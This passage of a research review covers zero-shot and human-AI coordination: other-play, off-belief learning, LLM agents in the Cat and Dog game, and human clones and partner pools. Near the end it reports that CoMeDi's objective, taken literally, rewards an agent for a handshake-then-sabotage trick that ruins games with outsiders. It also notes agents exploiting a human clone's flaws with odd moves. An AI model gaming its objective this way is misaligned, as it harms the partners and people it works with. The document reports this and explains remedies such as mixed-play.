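In practice, training can narrow a model even further than the optimum requires. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to answer either "1" or "2", with the same reward for both. According to the theory, the model should have kept the base model's odds of giving each answer. Yet in every ordinary run except one, across several penalty strengths, it ended up giving only one answer, usually the "1" that the base model favoured.

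*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) offers an explanation. In its simplified model of training, the push an answer receives is its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average. Suppose "1" and "2" are both correct, and the model answers "1" half the time, "2" 30% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the average reward is 0.8. Both correct answers then have an advantage of 0.2, but "1" gets a push of 0.10 and "2" only 0.06, so the model favours "1" even more, although it is no better than "2". This effect weakens as mistakes become rare, and the calculation leaves out the KL penalty, which pulls the odds back towards the base model's. The effect may still explain why runs with a weak penalty overshoot.

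GX-Chen and colleagues prevented much of the narrowing by changing the rewards. They gave extra reward to good answers that the base model rarely produced, and in many runs the model then learned to give "1" and "2" about equally often. The model could keep both answers, but the ordinary objective didn't reward it for doing so.

### Narrow outputs and the ability to adapt

The mathematics describes how often a model gives each answer to a particular prompt. A conversation changes the prompt, which changes the base model's odds of giving each answer. A model that almost always starts with one convention might therefore switch after seeing its partner use another.

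An invented example shows how much evidence the switch could take. Suppose the base model starts with even odds between conventions A and B, and each time the partner uses B, the model multiplies its odds on B by nine, as in the earlier example of "the skater" and "the dancer". Suppose also that training gives A an extra reward of 0.1 in every conversation, whatever the partner does.

| Inverse temperature β | Odds of A over B before the partner has done anything | Times the partner must use B before the model favours B |
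|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 to 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 148 to 1 | 3 |
| 100 | about 22,000 to 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | about 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 | 46 |

At a β of 50, the model appears almost completely fixed on A, but it would switch to B after three examples. At a β of 1,000, few people would wait long enough to see it change. A narrow default is therefore weak evidence of brittleness. Training could even make the model adapt faster if the reward favoured whichever convention the partner was using.

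The example may understate the problem, because it assumes that the model learns from the conversation as well after training as before. One-sided training may damage that ability too. Dierking and colleagues found that such training weakened models' ability to follow even explicit instructions to take the other side.

The self-play argument has a similar limit, since it concerns what training rewards and not what the programs can learn. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) show in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* that agents that learn together can settle on brittle conventions that fail with partners who do not adapt. The same models learned to act on what they observed when the task required it. The researchers blame the design of the tests, many of which agents can pass with simple conventions, without paying much attention to their surroundings or each other.

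A single convention may also be good enough if nearly everyone shares it. In the ten-round game, an agent that always plays A earns 10 points with a partner who always plays A and nothing with one who always plays B. The agent that searches for a match by trial and error averages 9 with either. The rigid agent has the higher average once more than 90% of partners play A. A developer who looks only at the average could then reasonably train for the majority convention, but partners who play B would score zero in every game.

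## The case for a single policy that avoids arbitrary conventions

A developer who trains an agent for the majority convention leaves everyone else with a partner they can't work with. Some researchers instead want to train an agent to avoid arbitrary conventions, meaning those that could just as well have been different. Such an agent is still narrowly aligned, because it behaves the same way with every partner. But if its behaviour follows from the rules and rewards of the task, any sensible partner could work out what it will do. Defenders of this view accept the criticism of self-play, but they blame the arbitrariness of the agent's conventions rather than its reliance on a single policy.

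### Other-play and the odd lever

Other-play, the training method that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes use of a game's symmetries, the relabellings that leave its rules and scores unchanged. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected score of the two players' strategies. Other-play looks for the strategies that maximise

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random, with all of them equally likely, and φ(π₂) is the partner's strategy after the relabelling. In practice, the training program gives each player a separate random relabelling at the start of every game. In Hanabi, one player's red may be the other's blue, so a private meaning for red hints earns nothing.

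In the A-or-B game, swapping the two letters is a symmetry. If each player chooses A with probability p, they match with probability p² + (1 − p)² when the partner's letters are unchanged, and 2p(1 − p) when they are swapped. The training score averages the two, which gives 0.5 whatever p is. Training therefore doesn't push the players towards one letter, but it also can't help them match. To match more often, they need an option that differs from the rest.

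Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a version of their ten-lever game. Nine levers pay 1.0 and one pays 0.9, and the players get paid only if they both choose the same lever. Self-play settles on one of the nine better levers. Two agents from separate runs then match about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one of its kind, so no relabelling can turn it into a different lever. If an agent chooses it with probability q and otherwise picks one of the others, the other-play score is

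0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9.

The expected score is 0.9 when both agents always choose the odd lever (q = 1) and 0.11 when they never do (q = 0), and no value of q gives more than 0.9. In 30 training runs, other-play agents learned to choose the odd lever and scored 0.9 when paired with one another. Self-play agents scored 1.0 in training but failed to coordinate when paired with agents from other runs.

The odd lever is a good choice only if the partner reasons the same way. Hu and colleagues assume it does, because their method is meant for partners who are also prepared for strangers. An other-play agent would score nothing in every game with a self-play partner that never chooses the odd lever. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that the best reply to a mixed group of self-play agents is to pick at random among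 the nine better levers. People might well notice the odd lever and choose it, as most of Schelling's respondents chose heads, but that is a fact about people and can't be derived from the mathematics.

Hu and colleagues used other-play to train Hanabi agents to avoid colour conventions. The average cross-play score rose from 2.52 with self-play to 15.32 with other-play. For agents that also learned to predict which cards were playable, it rose from 17.65 to 22.07. In both cases, scores with training partners changed by less than 0.1 points.

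Other-play doesn't remove every arbitrary convention, though. One agent used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. This convention is arbitrary, because the hint could just as well have meant the fourth card, but relabelling the colours doesn't affect it.

### Where other-play leaves a choice open

Treutlein and colleagues show that other-play can have several best solutions that don't work together. In their example, two players each choose one of two levers in two rounds, gaining 1 point for a match and losing 1 for a mismatch. They see each other's first choice before the second round. Without shared labels for the levers, they can only choose at random in round one. If they match, both can repeat their choice in round two, or both can switch. Either plan earns 0.5 points on average, because the half of pairs that match in round one gain a point in round two,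 and the other gains and losses average zero. But if one player repeats and the other switches, a match in round one guarantees a mismatch in round two, and the average falls to −0.5. Training with other-play produced each plan about equally often.

Developers could fix this with a tie-break, a rule that ranks the best solutions. Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with a shared tie-break is optimal in their formal version of the problem. In their experiments, every developer scored strategies with the same neural network, whose settings were random. They regard this success as a sign that the formal problem is wrong, because agreeing on an arbitrary ranking amounts to agreeing on an arbitrary convention. They would allow developers to share only general ideas, such as a preference for simple strategies, which might favour repeating a choice that has just worked. They admit that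 the line between a general idea and an implementation detail is vague.

Other-play also needs a list of the game's symmetries, which Cui and colleagues note are computationally hard to find. Their k-level method doesn't need the list because it starts from a partner that moves at random. They got better results by training all the levels at once, which kept each agent from overfitting to a fixed partner on the level below.

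A more basic problem is that these methods assume everyone knows exactly the same game. Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of rescue robots from different manufacturers in an earthquake zone, whose sensors give each a slightly different picture of the task. The researchers treat the true task as hidden, with each agent seeing it imperfectly, and train agents on many such tasks. The agents then no longer need identical descriptions of the task, but their developers must still agree on which tasks are likely and how the descriptions go wrong.

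### Off-belief learning

A Hanabi player who hears that a card is green knows that it is green. A player who also assumes that partners only point out playable cards will conclude that the card is playable, but this conclusion is reliable only if the partner follows that convention. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) calls the first kind of information grounded. Its method trains an agent to use grounded information as well as possible without relying on conventions.

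The method starts with a fixed policy π₀, usually one that moves at random, and derives a new policy, π₁. An agent following π₁ interprets every earlier move as if π₀ had made it, but plans as if everyone will follow π₁ from now on. A random player is as likely to hint at a useless card as at a playable one, so the agent learns from a hint only what it literally states. The agent still gives helpful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on the facts.

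This division between past and future separates off-belief learning from training an agent to play well with a random partner. An agent trained with a random partner has no reason to give hints, since it expects the partner to ignore them.

For each action a that a player could take after seeing the history τ, the method computes Q(a | τ), the expected score from that point on. It averages over what the hidden cards could be if π₀ had made the earlier moves, and assumes that π₁ makes the later ones. The agent then chooses actions with probability

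π₁(a | τ) = exp(Q(a | τ)/T) / Σ exp(Q(a′ | τ)/T),

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. When T is small, the agent nearly always takes the best action, and it gives equally good actions the same probability.

Hu and colleagues prove that each starting policy π₀ leads to exactly one π₁. At the last move of a game, π₀ determines what the player believes and no later moves remain, so the formula gives a single answer. That answer fixes the value of each option at the move before, and so on back to the start. In self-play, by contrast, what a player should believe depends on the partner's habits, which are still changing.

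They tested the method on a small game in which Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog and Bob can guess which it is. Alice can turn on a light that Bob sees, leave it off, give up 5 points to remove the barrier between them, or end the game and gain 1 point. If the game continues, Bob can either guess, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or decline and gain 0.5. Both players share the score.

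Off-belief learning solves the game in two steps. If Bob sees only the light, he treats it as a random act that reveals nothing. A guess is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, so he takes the 0.5. Alice can foresee this, so signalling is worth 0.5 to her, compared with 1 for ending the game and 10 − 5 = 5 for removing the barrier. She therefore removes the barrier. In ten separate runs, the off-belief agents found this solution and scored 5 with each other. Self-play agents used the light and scored 10 in about half the pairings and −10 in the rest.

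Developers can repeat the process to restore some inference in a controlled way. A level 2 agent interprets past moves as if a level 1 agent had made them, a level 3 agent as if a level 2 agent had, and so on. A level 2 Hanabi player who sees a partner pass up an apparently good move can infer that the partner knows a reason not to make it. These meanings develop from sensible literal play, so separate developers should arrive at the same ones.

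| Method | Hanabi score with itself | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |

Level 1 plays Hanabi without conventions, and it knew for certain the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards it played. Level 2 recovered most of the points that level 1 loses by taking hints literally. With a partner that mostly hints colours, level 4 averaged 21.78 points, while other-play averaged 4.05. Level 4 also scored higher than other-play when paired with a program trained on human games, although it scored well below its results with other level 4 players.

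The guarantee of a single answer applies only when players take turns. In the A-or-B game, where both choose at once, off-belief learning is the same as self-play and could end on either letter. Developers can treat one player as moving first, but the result may depend on which one they pick. In the pet game, the higher levels diverged between runs despite the proof, because some situations came up too rarely for the agents to learn them accurately.

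### Language models in the Cat and Dog game

A language model can play a game without training on it by reasoning from a written description, so it might work out for itself that a convention is arbitrary and avoid it. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* with the pet game, which they call Cat and Dog. They told the models that their partners could be different models working independently, and asked them to aim for a good score with those partners. Some models acted as text agents, choosing each move during the game. Others acted as code agents, writing a program for both roles in advance.

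The text agents scored well below the guaranteed 5 points when different models played together. Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, recognised that neither meaning of the light was better and that removing the wall was safe. It still signalled, reasoning that switching the light on would usually go with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, called "light on = dog" the natural convention because an active signal suggests a warning. If both models kept to these readings, every guess would be wrong and they would lose 10 points in every game.

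Among the other models, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Ministral-14B turned on the light no matter which animal they saw, so even a copy of the same model couldn't have told from it which animal was there. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe solution. As Alice, they removed the wall, and as Bob, they declined to guess when they saw only a light.

When Hayler and colleagues told the models that their partner was an identical copy, coordination got worse. A model that consistently identified the same convention as natural could have scored 10 by following it. But GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, and turned on the light for both animals. Each model seemed to rely on a shared convention without having a consistent one of its own.

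Wording also mattered. The GPT models removed the wall more often when the signals were red and blue lights instead of on and off, although the payoffs were the same. Among the code agents, some programs put cat before dog and on before off, so a lit bulb meant a cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so an unlit bulb meant a cat. Alphabetical order wouldn't produce the same convention in every language either, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

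Programs written by five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast) averaged 9.75 when one program played both roles. When programs by different models played together, they averaged −0.51, close to the zero that players would get by picking a meaning at random.

More capable models were not reliably better at this. The table shows how often three newer models removed the wall when Hayler and colleagues varied how much the models could reason before acting.

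| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal, but GPT-5 mini got worse with more of it, and its average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues report the same tendency for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores of 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 each have a standard error of about 1, so they show no clear trend. When the smaller models reasoned for longer, they more often ended up assuming that a shared convention existed.

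The experiments don't show whether these failures come from poor reasoning about what the partner believes or from not noticing that the players have no convention to rely on.

### A shared written rule in nine games

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text of general principles, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, and give it to all their agents. It serves the same purpose as a shared learning rule in zero-shot coordination, since it isn't specific to any game. Under their handwritten version, the agent must avoid any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. It does this by checking whether a different signalling convention would work equally well, and whether the two players could swap the roles it has assigned them.

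The text worked very well in Cat and Dog. Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 played in all 16 combinations of Alice and Bob, five games each, and every game ended with the safe 5. Without the text, the averages ranged from −1 to 7. The range was the same when the researchers gave the models worked examples of good coordination in other games, so the models seem to have gained more from an explicit principle than from examples they had to generalise from.

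The full test had nine games, which each model played with a copy of itself. The table gives the share of games that ended in a coordination failure, meaning a score at or below that game's threshold, before and after the researchers added the text.

| Game | What the players must do | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Reveal the animal at a cost, or signal it for free | 53% → 0% | 9% → 0% |
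| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Solve a similar problem ten times in a row, with levers in place of animals | 4% → 0% | 16% → 0% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions with permuted signals | The same, but Alice can't tell which signal each of her buttons shows to Bob | 8% → 4% | 14% → 2% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a card through a move, using the one convention that earns 10, or take a safe 8 | 23% → 5% | 10% → 18% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | The same, but with two equally good conventions | 21% → 3% | 20% → 13% |
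| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that breaks if both players stay on it for too long | 14% → 30% | 10% → 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Swap ends through a gap with room for one | 0% → 0% | 2% → 2% |
| Matrix Game | Pick a row and a column that meet at a paying cell, with no uniquely best one | 34% → 3% | 22% → 16% |
| Permuted Levers | Choose the same one of five levers, which each player sees in a different order | 2% → 2% | 2% → 2% |

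Failures became rarer in six games for Grok and five for GPT-5.2. The text helped the code agents much less. In Cat and Dog, it raised their average score with other models' programs from −0.51 to 4.46, but in most other games it made little difference or lowered the score. Text agents playing a small version of Hanabi didn't improve either.

Hayler and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 revise the handwritten text repeatedly, keeping changes that improved coordination in Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. The resulting text was about two thirds shorter. Under it, the agent should prefer actions that make sense under several plausible readings by the partner, and avoid actions that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. As a text agent, Grok 4.1 Fast did better with this text than with the handwritten one. Other models' programs improved modestly. The new text may also suit human partners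 better, because it has the agent consider how a partner could read an action and doesn't rule out conventions as such.

### What the agent loses by avoiding conventions

Critics object that people do use arbitrary conventions, so an agent that ignores them will settle for a safe result when a better one was available. It may also misjudge how others read its moves, since an agent that gives only literal hints can't stop its partner from reading more into them. In one of the small Hanabi games, Gemini 3 Pro gave a hint that pointed out two cards of rank one. One was playable, and the other was a useless duplicate of a card already on the table. Many human players follow the "Good Touch Principle", under which a hint only points out cards that the team will eventually play. GPT-5.2 assumed that Gemini was following it, played the useless card and lost the team's only life.

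The agent would also ignore conventions that form during play. Pairs in the tangram experiments came to rely on their shared names within a few rounds. An off-belief agent that starts from a random policy would treat even the tenth use of a name as a random act. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people often adapt to each other and introduce conventions mid-game, and that their method doesn't capture this.

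The Ad-Hoc Conventions game measures the loss. Revealing the answer every time earns 5 points a round, or 50 over ten rounds. With the handwritten text, both models did this and scored 50. Without it, Grok 4.1 Fast had averaged 95.8 and GPT-5.2 82.7. The change appears as an improvement in the table above because 50 is just above the failure threshold of 49.5. The text prevented a small number of failures but lowered the average score by between a third and a half.

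Avoiding conventions can also lower scores when the players already share one. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, nearly all the programs matched move A with card 1 and move C with card 2. The payoffs don't favour this convention over its opposite, but the order of the letters and numbers made it stand out. Programs by different models averaged 9.53 out of 10. With the handwritten text they averaged 7.10, less than the 8 they could have had without signalling.

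Hayler and colleagues answer that under-coordination is the better of the two errors, because an agent that wrongly assumes a shared convention can fail catastrophically. The Brittle Bridge results support them. Players lose 1 point each turn and 1,000 if the bridge collapses. With the text, Grok 4.1 Fast failed more than twice as often, because the players got stuck waiting for each other. But its average score improved from −149.7 to −15.9, because waiting loses far fewer points than breaking the bridge.

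Which error is worse therefore depends on the stakes and on how likely the partner is to share the convention. In Cat and Dog, let s be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intends, and suppose that he always guesses. Signalling is then worth

10s − 10(1 − s) = 20s − 10,

which is more than the safe 5 only if s is above 0.75. Two people from Schelling's heads-or-tails sample would match at about that rate, so even a fairly strong shared sense of what stands out would barely justify the risk. If a wrong guess cost nothing, signalling would be the better choice whenever s was above 0.5.

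The agent's role also matters when its partner is a person who has never seen the written rule, because avoiding conventions protects the agent from being misunderstood but doesn't help it understand others. If the agent is Alice, it can remove the wall, and the person will see the animal and guess correctly. If the agent is Bob and the person signals with the light, the agent takes 0.5 points, however clear the signal seemed to the person.

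The reply is weakest when the same partners meet repeatedly, because they can learn a convention at little risk. In the version of Ad-Hoc Conventions with permuted signals, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a program in which Alice always uses the same button for the same lever. Bob declines to guess in the first round, sees which lever was correct and works out what the signals mean, so the players need no prior agreement about any signal's meaning. He then guesses correctly in the other nine rounds, for a total of 90.5.

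They do need to agree on how to learn. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote a similar program in which Alice spends the first two rounds pressing the buttons in a fixed order, whatever the correct lever is, so that Bob can see which signal each button produces. This plan earns 81 when the same program plays both roles. But Gemini's Bob would treat the first practice press by Grok's Alice as a message about the lever, and could learn the signals backwards.

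## The case for training with human data or many different partners

The programs that Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast wrote could learn a partner's signals only if the partner taught them in the expected way. Many researchers think agents should train with more kinds of partner before they work with people. These researchers blame brittleness on the narrow range of partners in training and don't object to conventions themselves. Some train agents with programs that imitate people, others use a pool of varied programs, and a few combine the two.

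### What an agent gains by adapting

Suppose that each partner sticks to one convention for T rounds, and that a share p of partners use the same convention as the agent. A fixed agent, which never changes its convention, averages pT matches per partner. An adaptive agent starts with the same convention but, after a first failure, switches to whatever the partner has just done. It fails once with each partner who uses a different convention and never with the others, so it averages T − (1 − p) matches. With p = 0.7 and T = 10, the fixed agent averages 7 matches and the adaptive one 9.7. With T = 1, both average 0.7, because the adaptive agent has no second round in which to switch.

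The gain is (1 − p)(T − 1), and all of it goes to partners whose conventions differ from the agent's. In the ten-round example, three partners in ten go from no matches to nine, and results for the other seven don't change.

The agent also needs to see what its partner did. In a game with ten equally common levers (p = 0.1), an agent that sees its partner's choice averages 9.1 matches in ten rounds. If it learns only that they failed to match, it has to try the other levers one by one, and it fails five times on average when the partner uses a different lever. Its average across all partners drops to 5.5 matches. The calculation assumes that the partner keeps choosing the same lever, since two partners who both adapt can keep failing to match.

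To train an agent that adapts, developers usually build a pool of partners P and look for the best response to it, which is the policy

π* = argmax_π E_{π′∼P} [ J(π, π′) ].

J is again the expected score, and π′ is a partner drawn at random from the pool. If half the pool always plays A and half always plays B, training with the pool, unlike self-play, favours an agent that copies its partner's last choice over one that always makes the same choice. The agent must remember earlier rounds to copy its partner. The pool must also resemble the partners the agent will eventually meet, and researchers disagree about how to build such a pool.

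### Imitating people

The most direct approach is to fill the pool of training partners with imitations of people. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why this matters more in cooperative games than in competitive ones. An agent that expects perfect play can still do well against a person who makes mistakes, but it can do badly when that person is its partner. In the paper's competitive example, the agent expects 3 points against a perfect opponent and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In its cooperative example, the agent aims for a shared score of 8, but the person makes a mistake and both get 1.

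Behavioural cloning trains a program on records of human play to predict what a person would do. Each moment in a recorded game becomes an example, in which the input is what the player could see and the answer is the player's next action. Training minimises the average of −log π(a | τ), where π(a | τ) is the probability the program gave to the action a that the person took after seeing τ. The trained program imitates the average player in the records, including that player's mistakes.

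A clone can play with people directly, but Carroll and colleagues got better results by training a best response to it. They kept the clone fixed and used reinforcement learning to find the policy that scored highest alongside it. For each Overcooked kitchen, they recorded about 16 games between people and split the records in half. They used one half to build the clone for training and the other to build a human proxy, a program that stands in for people in tests. Agents trained with the clone scored higher with the proxy than self-play agents did, and the clone itself usually scored between the two. Tests with real people showed the same pattern less strongly.

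Clones behave strangely in situations that are rare in the records. Carroll and colleagues' clones sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a stuck clone move at random. Training with a weak clone can even be worse than training without one. In *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022), which used little human data and a wide range of kitchens, agents trained with ordinary clones did worse with simulated people than self-play agents did.

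Yang and colleagues improved the clones by starting each one from a self-play agent that could already cook in many kitchens, then tuning it on the human records. They reason that people play more like a good agent than like a random one, so the clone can use the scarce records to learn how people differ from good play instead of learning the basics of the game.

### Keeping reinforcement learning close to human play

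More data doesn't fully solve the problem, because an agent trained as a best response to a clone of human players can exploit the clone's flaws. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) cloned Hanabi players from about 235,000 games. Two copies of the clone averaged 19.72 points together, while the clone and its best response averaged 23.19. The researchers suspect that some of this improvement came from odd moves that happened to make the clone play better. The same moves might confuse a person or make them give up on the partner.

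One remedy is to penalise the agent for moving away from human play. Dizdarević and colleagues used such a penalty to build the human proxies for their Hanabi challenge, known as AH2AC2. They first cloned human players, then continued training in self-play to minimise the loss

L(θ) = (1 − λ) L_RL(θ) + λ D_KL(π_clone ‖ π_θ).

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as the policy π_θ scores more. The second term penalises the KL divergence between the clone and the policy,

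D_KL(π_clone ‖ π_θ) = Σ π_clone(a | τ) log[π_clone(a | τ) / π_θ(a | τ)],

summed over the possible actions a. With λ = 0 this is plain self-play, and with λ = 1 the policy has no reason to leave the clone.

The size of the penalty depends on which of the two policies comes first. If people give two hints equally often, training might make the policy drop one of them. In the penalty for language models described earlier, the trained model comes first, and dropping the hint adds at most log 2, or about 0.69. Here the clone comes first, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability of the dropped hint approaches zero. This version therefore strongly discourages losing a common human habit completely.

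The extra training made the proxies much more reliable. For the two-player proxies, average self-play scores rose by 3 and 4 points, to 22.55 and 22.97. The clones had lost all their points in 11% and 18% of games, while the proxies did so in at most 0.1%. But the proxies became somewhat worse at predicting people's moves, with accuracy falling by 3 and 8 percentage points, to 63%. Without the penalty, the policies became weak, incompatible with human play, or both.

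Hu and colleagues apply the same idea in three steps. They begin by making better imitations of people, using a search that looks ahead from each position and chooses actions with probability

P(a) ∝ π_clone(a | τ) exp(Q(τ, a)/λ),

where Q(τ, a) is the score the search expects after action a. This has the same form as the optimum for a reward-trained language model, with the clone as the base model and 1/λ in place of β. A large λ keeps the search close to typical human play, while a small one produces a stronger player. By varying λ, the researchers generated 250,000 games by imitation people of different skill levels, which took 500 graphics processors 42 hours.

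They next trained a best response to these imitations, which chose at each turn the action with the highest Q(τ, a) + λ log π_clone(a | τ). Here Q is the expected score from taking action a after history τ, and π_clone is the probability that the imitation would take that action. With λ set to 0.1, the agent prefers a move that people make one ninth as often as another only if its expected score is at least 0.1 × log 9, or about 0.22 points, higher. During real games, the agent also searches ahead to avoid disastrous moves in positions it never met in training.

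### Hanabi with strangers of different skill

Hu and colleagues tested this agent with 56 Hanabi players recruited from forums, social media and chat groups. Each played one game with a human expert, one with the plain best response to the clone and one with the new agent, in random order. The experts had all played for more than 500 hours. Usernames were random, and the agents paused before moving, so that players couldn't easily tell which partner was human. The table gives average scores, with standard errors after the ± sign. A team that lost all its lives scored zero.

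| Players, by their own description | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With the new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| 2 newcomers | 0 | 0 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

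The researchers conclude that the new agent outperforms experts as a partner for strangers. Its average lead is 2.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 if the two sets of games are treated as independent, so the result is only suggestive. The experiment also can't establish whether the new agent or the plain best response is the better partner. But both agents did at least roughly as well as experienced people with this mixture of partners, which self-play agents had not come close to doing.

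The human experts also seem brittle. They averaged 23 points with other experts, 15 with intermediate players and 9 with beginners. Skill explains part of the drop, since beginners make more mistakes with any partner. But beginners scored higher with the agents than with the experts, plausibly because the experts used advanced conventions. Hu and colleagues note that experienced players mostly play with people they know and discuss their strategies between games.

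In a second experiment, experts played up to 20 games each, alternating between the two agents and knowing which one they were playing with. They averaged 22.23 points and got a perfect score in 32% of games with the new agent, compared with 21.21 points and 23% with the plain best response. Neither difference meets the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.097 for points and 0.058 for perfect scores). Experts scored higher with both agents than in the first experiment, possibly because they had time to learn the agents' habits, though the two groups of experts may also have differed.

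### One community's conventions

Critics could object that human data replaces one narrow set of conventions with another. Dizdarević and colleagues built their proxies using games from one website, hanab.live, and all the games followed the H-Group conventions, a set of strategies that players there learn together. An agent trained on these games might work well with that community but badly with everyone else.

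Dizdarević and colleagues reply that the H-Group conventions are a collection of techniques, which players mix and adapt according to their strength. This shows that the records contain different styles, but different styles can still be compatible. The proxies scored consistently when paired with one another, which the researchers take as a sign that the proxies had converged on compatible strategies. That compatibility is reassuring for a test that should give repeatable results, but less so for a developer who wants an agent to encounter several incompatible conventions.

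Expert players' scores in Hu and colleagues' first experiment fit the objection. The training games all came from BoardGameArena, a site that experts tend not to use, and the plain best response averaged 6 points less with expert players than the human experts did. But it may have done worse because the training games included few players of that strength, not because the experts' conventions were unfamiliar.

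Records from several communities would help only if the clone could distinguish between the communities. Suppose half the people in the records always play A and half always play B. A clone without memory would play each letter half the time, which none of these people do. A clone with memory could learn that a player who started with A keeps playing A. Dizdarević and colleagues gave their proxies a memory of the game so far, so the proxies can respond to a partner who makes unexpected moves. It is harder to check whether they respond as people would, because the records don't include games with outsiders.

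### Pools of trained partners

Human records are expensive to collect and can raise privacy concerns, so other researchers build the whole pool of partners from trained agents. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced the best-known method, Fictitious Co-Play, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 Overcooked agents separately by self-play and saved each one before training, when it had reached half its final score, and at the end of training. They froze the 96 saved versions and trained a new agent as the best response to all of them.

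Some of these partners will have learned to pass an oncoming cook on the left, and others on the right. Their earlier versions stand in for less skilled partners. Because the partners are frozen, they can't adapt to the new agent, so it has to learn their habits.

Including unskilled partners in training helped a great deal. With a human proxy, agents trained on the full pool delivered 10.6 soups per game, while those trained only on the finished versions delivered 4.7. With partners that moved at random, the two groups delivered 8.6 and 1.0. Much of the benefit in these tests therefore came from training with partners who play badly, and playing with them is a different problem from playing with competent partners who have other conventions.

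Fictitious Co-Play also did better than a best response to a human clone, even when both played with a human proxy. But the clone was trained on little data, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games in each kitchen and used half of that data for the proxy. The comparison is a good argument for training with a pool of partners when human data is scarce, but a weaker one when developers have hundreds of thousands of games.

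Random variation between training runs may also fail to produce conventions that people use. In a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, for example, a person might prefer tomatoes. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a Fictitious Co-Play agent that ignored this preference and added onions to the person's tomatoes. The resulting soups matched no order and earned nothing. An agent may never encounter such a preference in training if its partners are trained only to maximize the score.

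### Searching for conventions that clash

Developers can also train partners to be different on purpose. A natural way is to reward each new partner for choosing different actions from the existing ones, but two cooks may take different routes to the same pot and still work together perfectly. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, measure difference by incompatibility instead. Their method, CoMeDi, trains partners one at a time. Each new partner πₙ should score well with its own copy and badly with every partner already in the pool D, so training maximises

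J(πₙ, πₙ) − α max_{π∈D} J(πₙ, π),

where α sets how much incompatibility counts. Suppose the pool for the ten-lever game already has an agent that picks the first lever, and α is 1. A second agent with the same habit is worth 1 − 1 = 0, and one that picks another lever is worth 1 − 0 = 1.

Taken literally, this objective rewards sabotage. A cook could start each game by putting a plate in an odd place, a signal that Sarkar and colleagues call a handshake. A copy of the cook would pick the plate up, and the two would then cook normally. Any other partner would leave the plate alone, and the cook would respond by ruining the game. The cook and that partner would look incompatible even if they otherwise cooked the same way.

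A training method called mixed-play prevents this sabotage. The game starts from a position reached through a random mix of moves with copies of the agent and moves with other partners. From there, the agent plays with its copy, without being told, and earns points for doing well. Because the agent can't tell from the earlier moves whether sabotage will earn points, its safest policy is to play in good faith.

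Sarkar and colleagues turn the pool into a single partner for people by training an agent to score well when paired with itself while imitating each convention in the pool. In their Overcooked tests with people, this agent outperformed agents from self-play and from a method that rewarded different actions.

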